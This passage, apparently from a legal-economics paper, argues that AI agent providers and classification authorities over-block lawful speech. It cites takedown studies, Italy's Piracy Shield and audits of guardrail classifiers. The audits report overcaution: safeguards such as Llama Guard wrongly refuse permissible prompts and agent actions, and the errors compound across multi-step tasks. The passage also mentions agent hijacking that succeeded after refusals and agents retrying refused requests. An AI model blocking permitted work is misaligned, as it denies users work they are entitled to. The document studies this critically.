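Say a provider earns 10 cents when its agent posts a complaint about a builder, and expects to pay $500 if the complaint is defamatory. The provider will then block any complaint with more than a 0.02% chance (0.10/500) of being defamatory. Now suppose the complaint is worth $50 to society, counting the writer and the neighbours it warns, and a defamatory one does $500 of harm. Blocking a complaint then benefits society only if that chance is above 10% (50/500). When the chance is between 0.02% and 10%, the provider protects itself by suppressing complaints that society would be better off with, which is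 collateral censorship.

A lot of speech can fall in that band. If 10,000 complaints each have a 1% chance of being defamatory, the provider blocks them all, about 100 unlawful and 9,900 lawful. Society gives up $500,000 of value to avoid $50,000 of harm.

Part of the loss would occur even if only the writer were liable. If posting the complaint is worth $20 to the writer, the writer's threshold is 20/500, or 4%, so the writer won't write complaints with p between 4% and 10%. The distinctive harm Wu identifies is the extra suppression of complaints with p between 0.02% and 4%. The writer also knows whether the builder left the roof unfinished, so the writer's estimate of p will often be close to zero when the provider's is not.

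The gap depends on how much of the harm the provider pays for. L is an average over all victims, most of whom don't sue. In this example the two thresholds meet when L is $1, because 0.10/1 is also 10%. The provider receives 0.2% of the complaint's value, so it over-blocks if it expects to pay for more than 0.2% of the harm and under-blocks if it expects to pay for less. People who think platforms face too little liability and people who think platforms censor too much may be assuming different values of L.

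Competition reduces over-blocking, because users leave services that refuse too much, but probably by less than some defenders of liability expect. If each refusal adds a 1% chance of losing a customer who pays $240 a year, the provider's stake rises from 10 cents to $2.50 and its threshold from 0.02% to 0.5%, which is still a twentieth of society's. The cost of defending meritless suits, meanwhile, encourages blocking. A one-in-10,000 chance of spending $5,000 on a suit the provider would win costs 50 cents on average, which is more than the original 10 cents, so the provider would block even a complaint it knew to be lawful.

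James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang develop the same comparison into a full economic model in *From the DMCA to the DSA*, a 2023 symposium issue of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. They rank a platform's content from best to worst, so that each successive item earns less, benefits society less and is more likely to be harmful. Under strict liability, the platform hosts content down to the point where an item's revenue equals the damages it expects to pay, which is the b/L rule with L set to the full harm. The best cutoff for society is where an item's total benefit equals its expected harm. The model assumes that society always gains more from an item than the platform does, so strict liability always removes too much.

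Without liability, a platform might block too little, by keeping harmful material that makes money, or too much, by dropping valuable material that loses money. Grimmelmann and Zhang also show that collateral censorship under strict liability requires both benefits that the platform doesn't capture and uncertainty about which items are harmful. A platform that received the full value of speech, or could identify harmful items perfectly at no cost, would block the right amount.

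Their model then lets the platform pay to find out whether an item is harmful. In the builder example, when p is 10%, society would gain from an investigation costing up to $45. The provider would never pay more than 10 cents, because that is all it can earn from a complaint that proves lawful, so it blocks the complaint without investigating. But if an investigation cost one cent and were always right, the provider would check nearly every complaint and post the lawful ones, unless more than 90% of complaints of that type were unlawful. This is the best economic argument for a classification authority, which could spread the cost of a good answer over millions of queries.

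### What a classification authority changes

Real verdicts will contain errors, and even rare errors matter because a provider that remains liable will block any complaint with more than a 0.02% chance of being unlawful. Suppose 1% of complaints are unlawful, and the authority prohibits 95% of the unlawful ones and wrongly prohibits 5% of the lawful ones. After an "allowed" verdict, the chance that a complaint is unlawful falls from 1% to about 0.05%, which is still high enough for the provider to block it. After a "prohibited" verdict, the chance rises to 16%, so about five in six prohibited complaints are lawful. A second review of each prohibited complaint would be worth up to about $42 to society, but the provider would not pay for one. Better information alone therefore does little to stop the blocking of lawful complaints.

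The law could also attach consequences to the verdict, and some of these are quite dangerous. Suppose it raises L from $500 to $5,000 for anyone who ignores a "prohibited" verdict. The writer who gains $20 and is 99% sure the complaint is true would have posted it, since 1% is below 4%. The threshold is now 0.4%, and the writer gives up. A fixed penalty for disobedience has a stronger effect, because the person pays it even if the complaint is lawful. If that penalty is F, the provider carries an item only when

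b > pL + F

If F is $1 and b is 10 cents, the provider blocks after every "prohibited" verdict, even when it knows the verdict is wrong, so it enforces the authority's opinion about the law instead of the law itself.

Immunity for following an "allowed" verdict has the opposite effect. It sets L to zero for those items, so the provider carries any that earn money. Whether this solves the problem depends on which choices the safe harbour covers. A one-sided safe harbour favours censorship if it protects only blocking. People whose messages the provider blocked can't sue it, but it relies on "allowed" at its own risk. Its threshold therefore stays at 0.02%, and the authority's mistaken prohibitions add to the provider's own. A two-sided safe harbour protects the provider whichever verdict it follows, so its own fear of liability no longer affects the outcome.

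A little more algebra shows what protection for blocking takes away. If wrongly blocking a lawful item would cost the provider w, it blocks only when

p > (b + w)/(L + w)

With w at $50, the threshold in the builder example rises from 0.02% to 9.1%, close to society's 10%. A safe harbour that covers only blocking sets w back to zero, which removes the only offset to L.

The two-sided version leaves the decision to the authority, and then the authority's own incentives matter. Suppose it suffers blame B for each unlawful item it allows and blame m for each lawful item it prohibits. It prohibits whenever

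p > m/(B + m)

If the authority hears only about what it wrongly allowed, m is zero, and it has reason to prohibit anything that carries any risk. If a wrongly allowed item counts against it 99 times as much as a wrongly prohibited one, its threshold is 1%. To match society's 10% in the builder example, the ratio would have to be nine to one. Public bodies rarely face a ratio that balanced, because a defamed builder can identify the post that did the damage, while the neighbours never learn about the warning they didn't get. An authority that charges the same fee for either answer has no commercial reason to favour allowing more. A two-sided safe harbour can therefore move collateral censorship from the provider to the authority without reducing it.

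### Liability regimes applied to agents

Existing law offers several ways of sharing out liability. They affect the provider, the principal and the authority differently.

| Regime | Provider | Principal | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Blocks above a very low probability of harm | Holds back less, having more to gain and better knowledge | Prohibits nearly everything doubtful if it must pay for what it allows |
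| Notice and takedown | Treats "prohibited" as notice and obeys | Loses the chance to act, often before arguing the point | Can issue mistaken notices cheaply |
| Conditional safe harbour | Obeys to keep protection for its whole business | Depends on the provider's caution | Sets the terms of protection if obeying it is the condition |
| Broad immunity | Filters mainly for commercial reasons | Remains liable for its own acts | Gives advice that providers can ignore |

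Strict liability does the least damage to speech when it falls on the principal, who has the most to gain from the act and usually knows the facts. Courts readily hold principals responsible for what their software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The case concerned negligence rather than strict liability, but the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

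But many principals cannot pay. Grimmelmann and Zhang describe a model by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier in which a platform connects buyers with sellers, and some of the sellers are harmful. If the sellers can pay damages in full, the best rule exempts the platform. If victims can't collect everything from the sellers, making the platform cover the rest improves welfare. For agents, this suggests keeping the retailer liable for its purchases and holding providers partly liable when anonymous principals use agents to sell dangerous goods. But the model concerns unsafe sellers, and extending its result to petitions and complaints would bring back the threshold problem.

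Spier and Van Loo (2025) trace how the law of platform liability developed separately for content moderation, e-commerce and intellectual property, and argue for basing it more firmly on economic reasoning. An agent that orders a lamp, reviews it and posts the manufacturer's photograph acts in all three areas within minutes, and its provider may face a different rule for each act.

#### Notice and takedown

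Under notice and takedown, a service becomes liable if someone tells it about unlawful material and it fails to act. The standard example is Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This approach is sensible when a copyright owner has already identified the infringing file, because the service doesn't have to search for it. But Grimmelmann and Zhang point out that owners can send notices without checking. If owners complain about everything, the service can't use the notices to tell which material infringes, yet it is on notice of all of it and faces something very close to strict liability. American law penalises knowing misrepresentation in a notice, but courts have accepted a sincere belief in infringement as a defence even when the belief is unreasonable.

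Agents fit this regime badly because much of what they do, such as sending an e-mail or cancelling a contract, takes effect at once and cannot be taken down like a post on a website. Notice is therefore useful only if it arrives before the act, as a "prohibited" verdict does. Such verdicts have the same weakness as other notices, since an authority that answers in milliseconds and faces no penalty for mistakes has little reason to investigate. Liability based on knowledge also discourages the provider from asking, because a logged "prohibited" verdict could prove in court that it knew. The provider may therefore prefer a compliance layer that sends very few queries, unless the law requires more.

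The EU's Digital Services Act handles notices more carefully. A hosting service, which stores material for its users, loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act. A private notice counts as giving it that knowledge only if a diligent service could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor. It also lets member states appoint "trusted flaggers", whose notices get priority and who must work accurately and objectively. A trusted flagger is perhaps the closest existing equivalent to a classification authority, though it reports material already online, and the platform still decides.

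Recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make prior checks more attractive. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), an unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The Court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data under EU data protection law and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid that responsibility. Before publishing advertisements, such a marketplace must identify those containing sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent.

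The woman's injury shows that takedown can come too late. The ruling also gives marketplaces a strong reason to refuse anything that appears to mention a third person's health, politics or sex life. It concerns data protection and does not abolish the hosting exemption for defamation or other illegal content. Still, a provider whose agents publish advertisements could read it as a reason to buy norm checks on them before publication.

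The Court had taken a more restrictive view of filtering in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). It upheld a copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads, on the understanding that the filters would not block lawful material. In the Berkeley symposium, Martin Senftleben, João Pedro Quintais and Arlette Meiring rely on the ruling to argue that filters should be limited to "manifestly infringing" uploads, but they criticise the Court for trusting platforms and users to protect rights that the state should protect. Applied to agents, their limit would confine compulsory checks to obviously illegal acts. The retailer's disputed supplier would fall outside it, because no software could quickly determine whether dropping the supplier was lawful.

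#### Fault

A fault rule holds a provider liable only for carelessness. China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in 2026 on fault for software-based AI, but lower courts were already using the idea. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a user's claim over a chatbot's false answer about a university. It treated the chatbot as a service subject to a fault rule rather than a product subject to strict liability.

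In principle, liability based on fault can close the gap between the provider's threshold and society's. If a court treated carrying the builder complaint as careless only when the chance of defamation exceeded 10%, a provider could safely carry everything below that level. But to set that level, judges would have to estimate the harm, the benefit and the probability. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that a standard set too low approaches strict liability and one set too high approaches immunity. Even under the best standard, a platform is too quick to remove doubtful items that it should investigate.

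If a classification authority existed, a judge who didn't want to estimate probabilities could simply ask whether the provider followed the authority's verdict. If courts always judged a provider's care by whether it complied, the authority would set the legal standard, whatever legislators intended. A court could avoid this by treating a verdict as one piece of evidence and letting the provider show that it had good reason to disagree.

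#### Conditional safe harbours

Under a conditional safe harbour, a service keeps its immunity as long as it meets a general standard of conduct. Section 512 requires a reasonable policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts, and a service without one can lose protection even for material that other users posted. The danger is that falling slightly short of the standard can bring a large liability. After courts found that the internet provider Cox had an inadequate policy, a jury awarded music companies $1 billion, although an appeals court later threw out the award.

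Suppose a provider's agents carry a million items a year, each with a 0.01% chance of being unlawful. At $500 for each unlawful item, the provider's expected liability without immunity would be $50,000 a year. If immunity depends on obeying every verdict, the provider would risk that $50,000 by ignoring a single mistaken prohibition to earn 10 cents. The condition therefore gives the provider a financial reason to refuse any petition the check prohibits, even if nobody threatens it over that petition.

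Gellis (2024), in *Jawboning in Plain Sight*, argues that Section 512 already puts unconstitutional pressure on speech. "Jawboning" usually means officials informally pressuring a company. Gellis sees the same coercion in the statute itself, because providers need its protection and give up their users' expression to keep it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators?* takes nearly the opposite view. It would protect providers from liability for users' illegal conduct only if they took reasonable steps to curb that conduct, with procedural limits to hold back weak lawsuits.

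These positions conflict less over agents than they first appear to. Most of Gellis's objection applies to conditions that require blocking particular messages, such as "block whatever the authority prohibits." A condition such as "keep a working complaints process" requires only general care.

#### Broad immunity

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, the leading example of broad immunity, protects online services from most claims over material that other people provide, even after a complaint. Its exceptions include intellectual property and federal criminal law. Congress passed it in 1996, partly in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court held a service liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Since an earlier ruling had protected a service that didn't moderate, platforms could avoid liability by giving up moderation,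 which Grimmelmann and Zhang show can leave society much worse off.

A law on agents could repeat that mistake. If running a compliance layer made a provider liable for everything the layer let through, a cautious company might not run one. Broad immunity avoids this and removes the legal incentive to over-block, so the layer's verdicts become advisory. But people like the builder would then have to pursue the person behind an agent, and may never find out who that is.

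### When the model writes the words

One objection is that this theory was made for bookshops and message boards, which distribute other people's writing. When an agent drafts a complaint, the provider's own model writes the text. On this view, the provider is a speaker, so the ordinary law of speech should apply to it, and it is a mistake to call its caution "collateral".

The objection is strong as a reading of Section 230. The immunity covers information "provided by another information content provider", and anyone who helps create or develop information is a provider of it under the statute. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics would not be protected. Senators introduced a bill that year to exclude generative AI expressly, but it did not pass.

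Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that a provider's liability for what its AI system says depends on how the system works. A system that only quotes other people's pages is closer to a search engine, while one that composes new text can invent accusations. An early version of ChatGPT falsely said that Lemley himself had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want courts to consider which technical precautions each rule would encourage. An agent may quote, summarise and compose within a single task, so its provider could be immune for one paragraph of a report and open to liability for the next.

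The objection doesn't defeat the economic theory, even if the provider loses the argument about Section 230. Wu criticises courts for asking who made up the words, and asks instead who has a speaker's interests. A blogger who repeats a rumour chose to spread it, so he counts as a speaker even if someone else started it. By contrast, the provider of a drafting agent supplied the model that produced the words, but it doesn't know the builder, has no grievance about the roof and earns 10 cents. The principal has the grievance, the facts and the wish to be heard. Under the inequality, these interests still lead the provider to block above 0.02%, whether a court calls it a speaker or an intermediary.

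The objection is stronger when no principal is trying to say anything. If someone asks a chatbot about a stranger's criminal record and it invents a conviction, Wu's case for immunity largely doesn't apply, because there is no other speaker to protect and the provider is best placed to reduce such errors. But readers can still lose lawful information. A provider that must pay for every false accusation, and earns almost nothing from a true answer, may stop its model from discussing anyone's alleged crimes. That would include the well-documented accusations against Richard Nixon, which Henderson and colleagues use as an example of a correct answer.

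Wu's other limit, on liability for an intermediary's own conduct, suggests a better basis for holding providers liable. A court can ask whether the provider tested its model for invented accusations, fixed the faults it found and kept its promises to customers. The provider has these duties however many principals use its agents, and it can meet them without guessing whether a particular complaint is true. But if the court infers carelessness from each harmful message, the provider again has a reason to block individual complaints.

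## How much lawful material earlier blocking systems removed

In theory, an intermediary that gains little from carrying an item, and could lose a lot by doing so, will block anything with more than a very small chance of being unlawful. Researchers have been able to test this prediction because governments and companies have been blocking material on the internet for more than twenty years.

Studies of blocking systems report their results in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some give the false-block rate, which is the share of permissible items that a system blocks. Others give the share of removed items that were lawful. Suppose 10 of 10,000 comments are unlawful, and a platform deletes 50 comments, 45 of them lawful. Then 90% of the deleted comments were lawful, but the false-block rate is only 0.45%, because 9,945 of the 9,990 lawful comments stayed online.

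### Notice and takedown

Some researchers tested hosts by sending them complaints that a careful reader would have rejected. Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (2004), in *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace*, posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a British internet provider and one by an American provider. They then alleged copyright infringement in the name of an invented Mill heritage foundation, although Mill died in 1873. The British provider removed the text. The American provider asked for the formal declarations that US law requires, and the researchers stopped there. Nas (2004), in *The Multatuli Project*, ran a similar test with a text from 1871, and seven of ten Dutch providers removed it.

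For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent notices with obvious defects to seven intermediaries. New rules gave them 36 hours to act on a complaint, and six over-complied. In 2015 the Indian Supreme Court narrowed those rules in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, so that intermediaries no longer have to act on a private complaint, only on a court order or a government notification.

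These experiments show that over-removal happens, but they are too small to show how often. Six out of seven companies removed lawful material, so the true rate among similar companies could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The researchers also wrote bad notices on purpose, so the results don't measure how many real notices are bad.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 copyright takedown requests from more than 108 million that a public archive had received over six months, most of them automated requests to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the sample, the material did not match the work it supposedly infringed. At that rate, the full set would include roughly 4.5 million such requests. About 28% of the sampled requests had features that raised clear questions about their validity, such as a plausible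 case for fair use.

The 4% is the more reliable number, because a questionable request can still be correct. Neither number is a removal rate, since the sample does not show which requests Google granted. The researchers also interviewed service providers, some of whom said they removed material when in doubt because they feared liability. Users rarely sent counter-notices, which American law provides as a way to get material restored.

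In *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) studied both sides of that problem in a laboratory. Some players acted as providers and decided whether to remove content after a complaint. Others acted as the content's creators and decided whether to object. When the payoffs imitated notice and takedown, providers removed too much and creators objected too rarely. Fiala and Husovec then added an independent body to settle disputes, with the provider bearing the cost if it had been wrong. Providers made fewer wrongful removals, and creators objected more often. Players risk only small sums in a laboratory, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real platforms. But the experiment supports the economic theory, because providers made fewer mistakes when they had to pay for them.

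The highest figures for lawful removals come from *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study by the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. The centre collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, checked later which had disappeared, and had lawyers assess those under national law. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform. Germany had the highest shares, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. A 2017 German law had introduced fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal content.

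The study can't establish that the fines caused the deletions. An outsider can't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter deleted a comment. Platforms also remove spam and insults under their own terms, which can prohibit lawful comments. The percentages are shares of the deleted comments, so they are not false-block rates.

### Piracy Shield

All these systems gave someone hours or days to think. Italy's Piracy Shield allows 30 minutes, which makes it the closest precedent for a real-time norm check. AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, runs it under a law that parliament passed unanimously in 2023 to stop illegal streams of live football during the match.

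*90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the platform works. A rights holder opens a ticket and enters the domain names or IP addresses it wants blocked, along with evidence of the illegal stream. (An IP address is the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and many unrelated websites can share one.) The platform stores the evidence, but nobody at AGCOM or the internet providers examines it before the block. The providers' systems collect the new entries and must block them within half an hour. The rights holder is legally responsible for any mistake.

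Italy's anti-piracy blocking platform, Piracy Shield, launched in early 2024. Within weeks, in February, a blocking request included an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. More than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy, and the platform had no procedure for unblocking anything. That October, a rights holder entered a Google domain that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and Italians lost both services for several hours.

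Those two mistakes were big enough to be widely noticed. Finding smaller ones required the list of blocked addresses, which AGCOM does not publish and has reportedly refused to release. Sommese and colleagues used a leaked copy with 10,918 IP addresses and about 42,700 domain names, and checked it against lookup pages run by AGCOM and an Italian internet provider. They then searched internet records for other websites that used the same IP addresses, and looked at the ones that still responded.

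Researchers found that in June 2025, Piracy Shield's blocks were affecting 510 working websites that had nothing to do with streaming. Another 665 had been affected earlier. On average, the blocks affected a domain for about 320 days. The sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. A Portuguese hosting company noticed only that its e-mail no longer reached Italian customers. It asked its supplier for a new address without learning that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one.

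These counts are probably too low. The researchers could not classify 804 of the 1,931 sites that responded in the June 2025 search, and they did not measure damage to services other than websites. But only nine of the 510 sites were Italian, and many of the others may have had few Italian visitors to lose.

The harm was also concentrated. 131 addresses, about 1.2% of those on the list, accounted for 508 of the 510 sites, and blocks on domain names accounted for the other two. This helps to reconcile the Italian results with *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020), which found that almost half the addresses on several security blocklists hosted a single domain, and concluded that such lists do minimal collateral damage. Most blocks on an address may hurt nobody else, while one mistake takes down 40,000 sites. An average error rate would hide that risk. A classification authority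 would run the same risk if its verdicts covered a whole website or company when only one page or transaction was unlawful.

Old blocks also cause errors. When streamers abandon an address, the hosting company rents it to somebody else, who is then blocked too. The researchers found that 98.6% of the addresses on the leaked list were still blocked. A norm check could avoid this by judging each query afresh, but the problem would return if the authority stored its verdicts to save time.

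France long used a slower blocking method. Its regulator verified each complaint, and the blocks expired after a set time. Sommese and colleagues think the expiry probably explains why they found few complaints of collateral damage there. France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocking.

Since Italy changed its rules in October 2024, the owner of a blocked address can ask AGCOM to lift the block. AGCOM must do so within five days if the owner shows that the address is not being used for anything illegal. AGCOM later added a page where anyone can check whether a given address is blocked. This helps owners who suspect a block, but the Portuguese company would not have known to look. The October 2024 changes also allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for illegal activity, without defining the word, and required virtual private networks and DNS resolvers (services that translate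 domain names into IP addresses) to block addresses too. In March 2025 AGCOM extended the system to live films and television series.

The system has kept growing. Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026), an aggregator's report, put the total in October 2026 at more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 actions against IP addresses. The main court challenge to the system has failed so far. According to Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, a regional court in Rome rejected Cloudflare's case against the platform on 17 July 2026 and upheld AGCOM's €14 million fine on the company. Cloudflare said it would appeal, arguing that the platform conflicts with EU law and lets private parties block without real oversight. EuroISPA's *Piracy Shield* (2025) also calls the approach flawed, though EuroISPA represents the internet providers that must do the blocking.

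Whether the blocks reduce piracy is unclear. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reported on an Italian study with a cautiously positive result. Sommese and colleagues found that 4,039 of 6,630 blocked domain names later pointed to at least one address that was not on the blocklist. This suggests that many streamers changed addresses to get around the blocks, which the nunnery had no reason to do. Both studies could be right if some viewers give up when a stream fails.

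### Errors in automated classifiers

Piracy Shield matches addresses against a list, but a norm check would more often have to interpret text or a proposed action, as moderation services and guardrails do now. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) summarises a discussion in which practitioners said that keyword and hash filters routinely remove lawful speech, including documentation of abuses. In one case, a mistranslation turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands. The discussion produced no error rates, but several audits have measured them.

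In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five services: OpenAI's moderation interface, Google's, Jigsaw's Perspective, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's moderation prompt for its model Claude. They gave each service about 544,000 online comments and similar short texts, plus about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They counted how often each service flagged text labeled acceptable.

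On the short texts, the false-block rate was about 20% for OpenAI and Llama Guard and 60% for the Anthropic prompt. On the longer ones, the rates were 3%, 6% and 8%. The gap between the two sets is larger than most of the gaps between the services, so a false-block rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

The audit mainly examined whether the services wrongly flag text about some groups more than others. For each of nine groups, the researchers divided the false-block rate on text about that group by the rate for the whole dataset, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Most services had a ratio of two or three for at least one group. The Anthropic prompt wrongly flagged about 25% of acceptable longer items about men, compared with 8% overall. Every service did poorly on text about non-Christian religions. The reasons for flagging followed stereotypes. Services tended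 to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about sexual orientation as sexual. Jigsaw, which had worked on the problem for years, came close to equal treatment for most groups, so these disparities are not inevitable.

The researchers also read a sample of 50 short texts that each service had wrongly flagged. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Anthropic's and 26 of Llama Guard's. This matters for agents that draft petitions, although politics may simply have been common in the comments overall. The audit used the 2024 versions of these services, and the labels are imperfect. For the plot summaries, the researchers treated anything rated PG-13 or milder as acceptable, but a company might reasonably be stricter.

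In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited three newer guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, and four filters that developers use to remove text before training a model. They took sentences from a large public web crawl and asked two annotators which sentences in a sample of 500 they would remove. The annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

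Those percentages are again shares of the flagged text, not of all acceptable text. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Such sentences are harder to classify than usual, so the error rate on ordinary text could be much lower. The two annotators, both linguistics students, disagreed on about 15% of their decisions.

Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias than the earlier audit's ratios because it counts correct flags as well as wrong ones, and sentences mentioning transgender people may include more real abuse. It also covers only sentences that a filter had already flagged. The most extreme result was for sentences mentioning Central Americans, 95.9% of which Llama Guard 3 flagged. But a list of sexual vocabulary matched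 99.3% of the same sentences, so the sample may have consisted largely of sexual material.

The three guardrails often disagreed. Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.34 and 0.30 against the other two on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people whose agents consulted different guardrails could easily get different verdicts on the same material.

### Twenty checks in a row

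A moderation service usually judges one text at a time, but an agent may need many verdicts to finish a task. The retailer's agent might need separate approval to contact suppliers, compare their prices, sign a contract and pay. If a classifier blocks a permissible action with probability x, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in n checks is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of 60 actions, such as sending an e-mail or transferring money, and it blocked 9% of the permissible ones. With x = 0.09 and 20 checks per task, the formula puts the chance of at least one wrongful block at 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. The agent would meet 1.8 wrongful blocks per task on average.

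The 9% comes from a handful of errors, since the set has only 60 actions and some were real violations. Ray found a similar rate, 10%, on 97 ordinary user requests from AgentDojo, a public test of how well agents resist hijacking. Other researchers found much lower rates on plain prompts. Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), and Llama Guard 3 flagged between 0.5% and 1.9% in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026). *PGuard* (2026) reports average rates of 3.69% to 5.05% for a newer family of guardrails on harmless real-world text queries, and higher rates on test sets built to provoke refusals.

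| Classifier and source | Permissible items tested | False-block rate | Chance of a wrongful block in 20 independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* | Harmless prompts | 0.5–1.9% | 10–32% |
| Llama Guard, *HE-Guardrail* | Harmless prompts | 1.83% | 31% |
| PGuard, *PGuard* | Real-world text queries | 3.69–5.05% | 53–65% |
| Llama Guard 3, Ray | Curated agent actions | 9% | 85% |
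| Llama Guard 3, Ray | AgentDojo user requests | 10% | 88% |

Even the lower rates would be a nuisance over 20 checks. To keep the chance of a wrongful block over those checks below 5%, the classifier could block only about one permissible action in 390. Layering several safeguards makes this target harder to reach. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), six safeguards together refused 56 of 100 harmless prompts.

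Real errors are correlated, though, because whatever confuses a classifier at the first step is often still there at the second. An agent booking speakers for a conference on suicide prevention will mention suicide in nearly every message, while an agent ordering printer paper will probably never write anything suspicious. In the extreme case, the classifier wrongly blocks every step of 9% of tasks and no steps of the rest. Its false-block rate is still 9%, but the chance that it wrongly blocks a task at least once falls from 85% to 9%.

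Suppose, more realistically, that the false-block rate is 2% for four-fifths of tasks and 37% for the remaining fifth, which again averages 9%. About 47% of all tasks then meet at least one wrongful block, including a third of the low-rate tasks and nearly all of the high-rate ones. Correlated errors therefore affect fewer people but block those people much more often. If the classifier reacts to words about religion or disability, as the audits suggest, the same people will be wrongly blocked repeatedly.

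A block also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran the same tasks with and without a classifier checking each action, and in some of them a hijacking succeeded only when the checks were on, because a refusal had led the agent to act differently. An agent may also reword a refused request and try again. If it retried once, with an independent 9% chance of refusal, both attempts would fail at a given step 0.81% of the time, and the chance of getting stuck somewhere in 20 steps would fall to 15%. A retry that mentions the same sensitive subject will help less. Retries also give prohibited requests a second chance to get through.

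### Under-blocking and resistance

Blocking systems also let through a lot of material they are supposed to stop. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Llama Guard 3 caught only about 30% of harmful prompts across 24 benchmarks. This makes its low false-block rate in the same tests less impressive, since a classifier that blocks few prompts of any kind will block few by mistake. Stranisci and colleagues likewise found that the training filters often missed explicit hate speech and private information.

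Legal orders also produce uneven results, with some internet providers blocking too little and others too much. After the EU banned several Russian state media outlets in 2022, *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) measured whether providers in member states were blocking the outlets' websites. Only 45% of the measurement points encountered any blocking of the outlets on the first sanctions list, and blocking of outlets added later was rarer. But some German providers kept blocking two domains after the regulator had removed them from its list.

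Some intermediaries refuse to comply. One of the seven companies in Dara's test did not give in, and the American host of Mill's essay asked for proper paperwork. Cloudflare has gone further in France, where a court ordered it to stop access to pirate sports streams "by any effective means". The company blocked the sites on its delivery network but not through its DNS resolver. Van der Sar reports in *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties in France* that the broadcaster Canal+ asked for penalties of €50,000 per site per day, and that the Paris court refused, relying partly on Canal+'s own statistics. The French order left the choice of method to Cloudflare, whereas Italian law names DNS providers explicitly, and the company's resistance in Italy has so far led to the €14 million fine.

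## Algorithm filing as control before release

Blocking orders like those against Cloudflare apply to services that are already running. A filing regime takes effect earlier, because it requires companies to register an algorithm or AI service with a public body. Filing for information lets regulators or the public know what exists, and a company only has to submit a complete form. Under filing for permission, a company can't launch until the regulator is satisfied, so the regulator decides what companies may offer.

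China runs the best-known filing regime for AI. The rules that created it describe filing as a way to inform the regulator, but the regulator now uses it to decide whether to permit chatbots and similar services.

### From notice to permission

China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina) took effect in March 2022. They cover systems that rank, recommend, filter or generate material for users, and systems that assign jobs to workers. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file. Roughly, these are services that could influence what many people think or bring people together to act, though the rules define neither phrase.

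Within ten working days of starting the service, a provider must report its name, the type and use of the algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, or one of its provincial offices then has 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, the regulator must accept the filing, publish it and issue a number, which the provider displays in its app or on its website. If the papers are incomplete, the regulator must explain what is missing.

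This filing only gives the regulator information, because the service is already running and the regulator can reject only an incomplete form. A provider that doesn't file gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) and a temporary ban on updating its information. The same rules require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations", but the regulator doesn't consider this when deciding whether to accept a filing.

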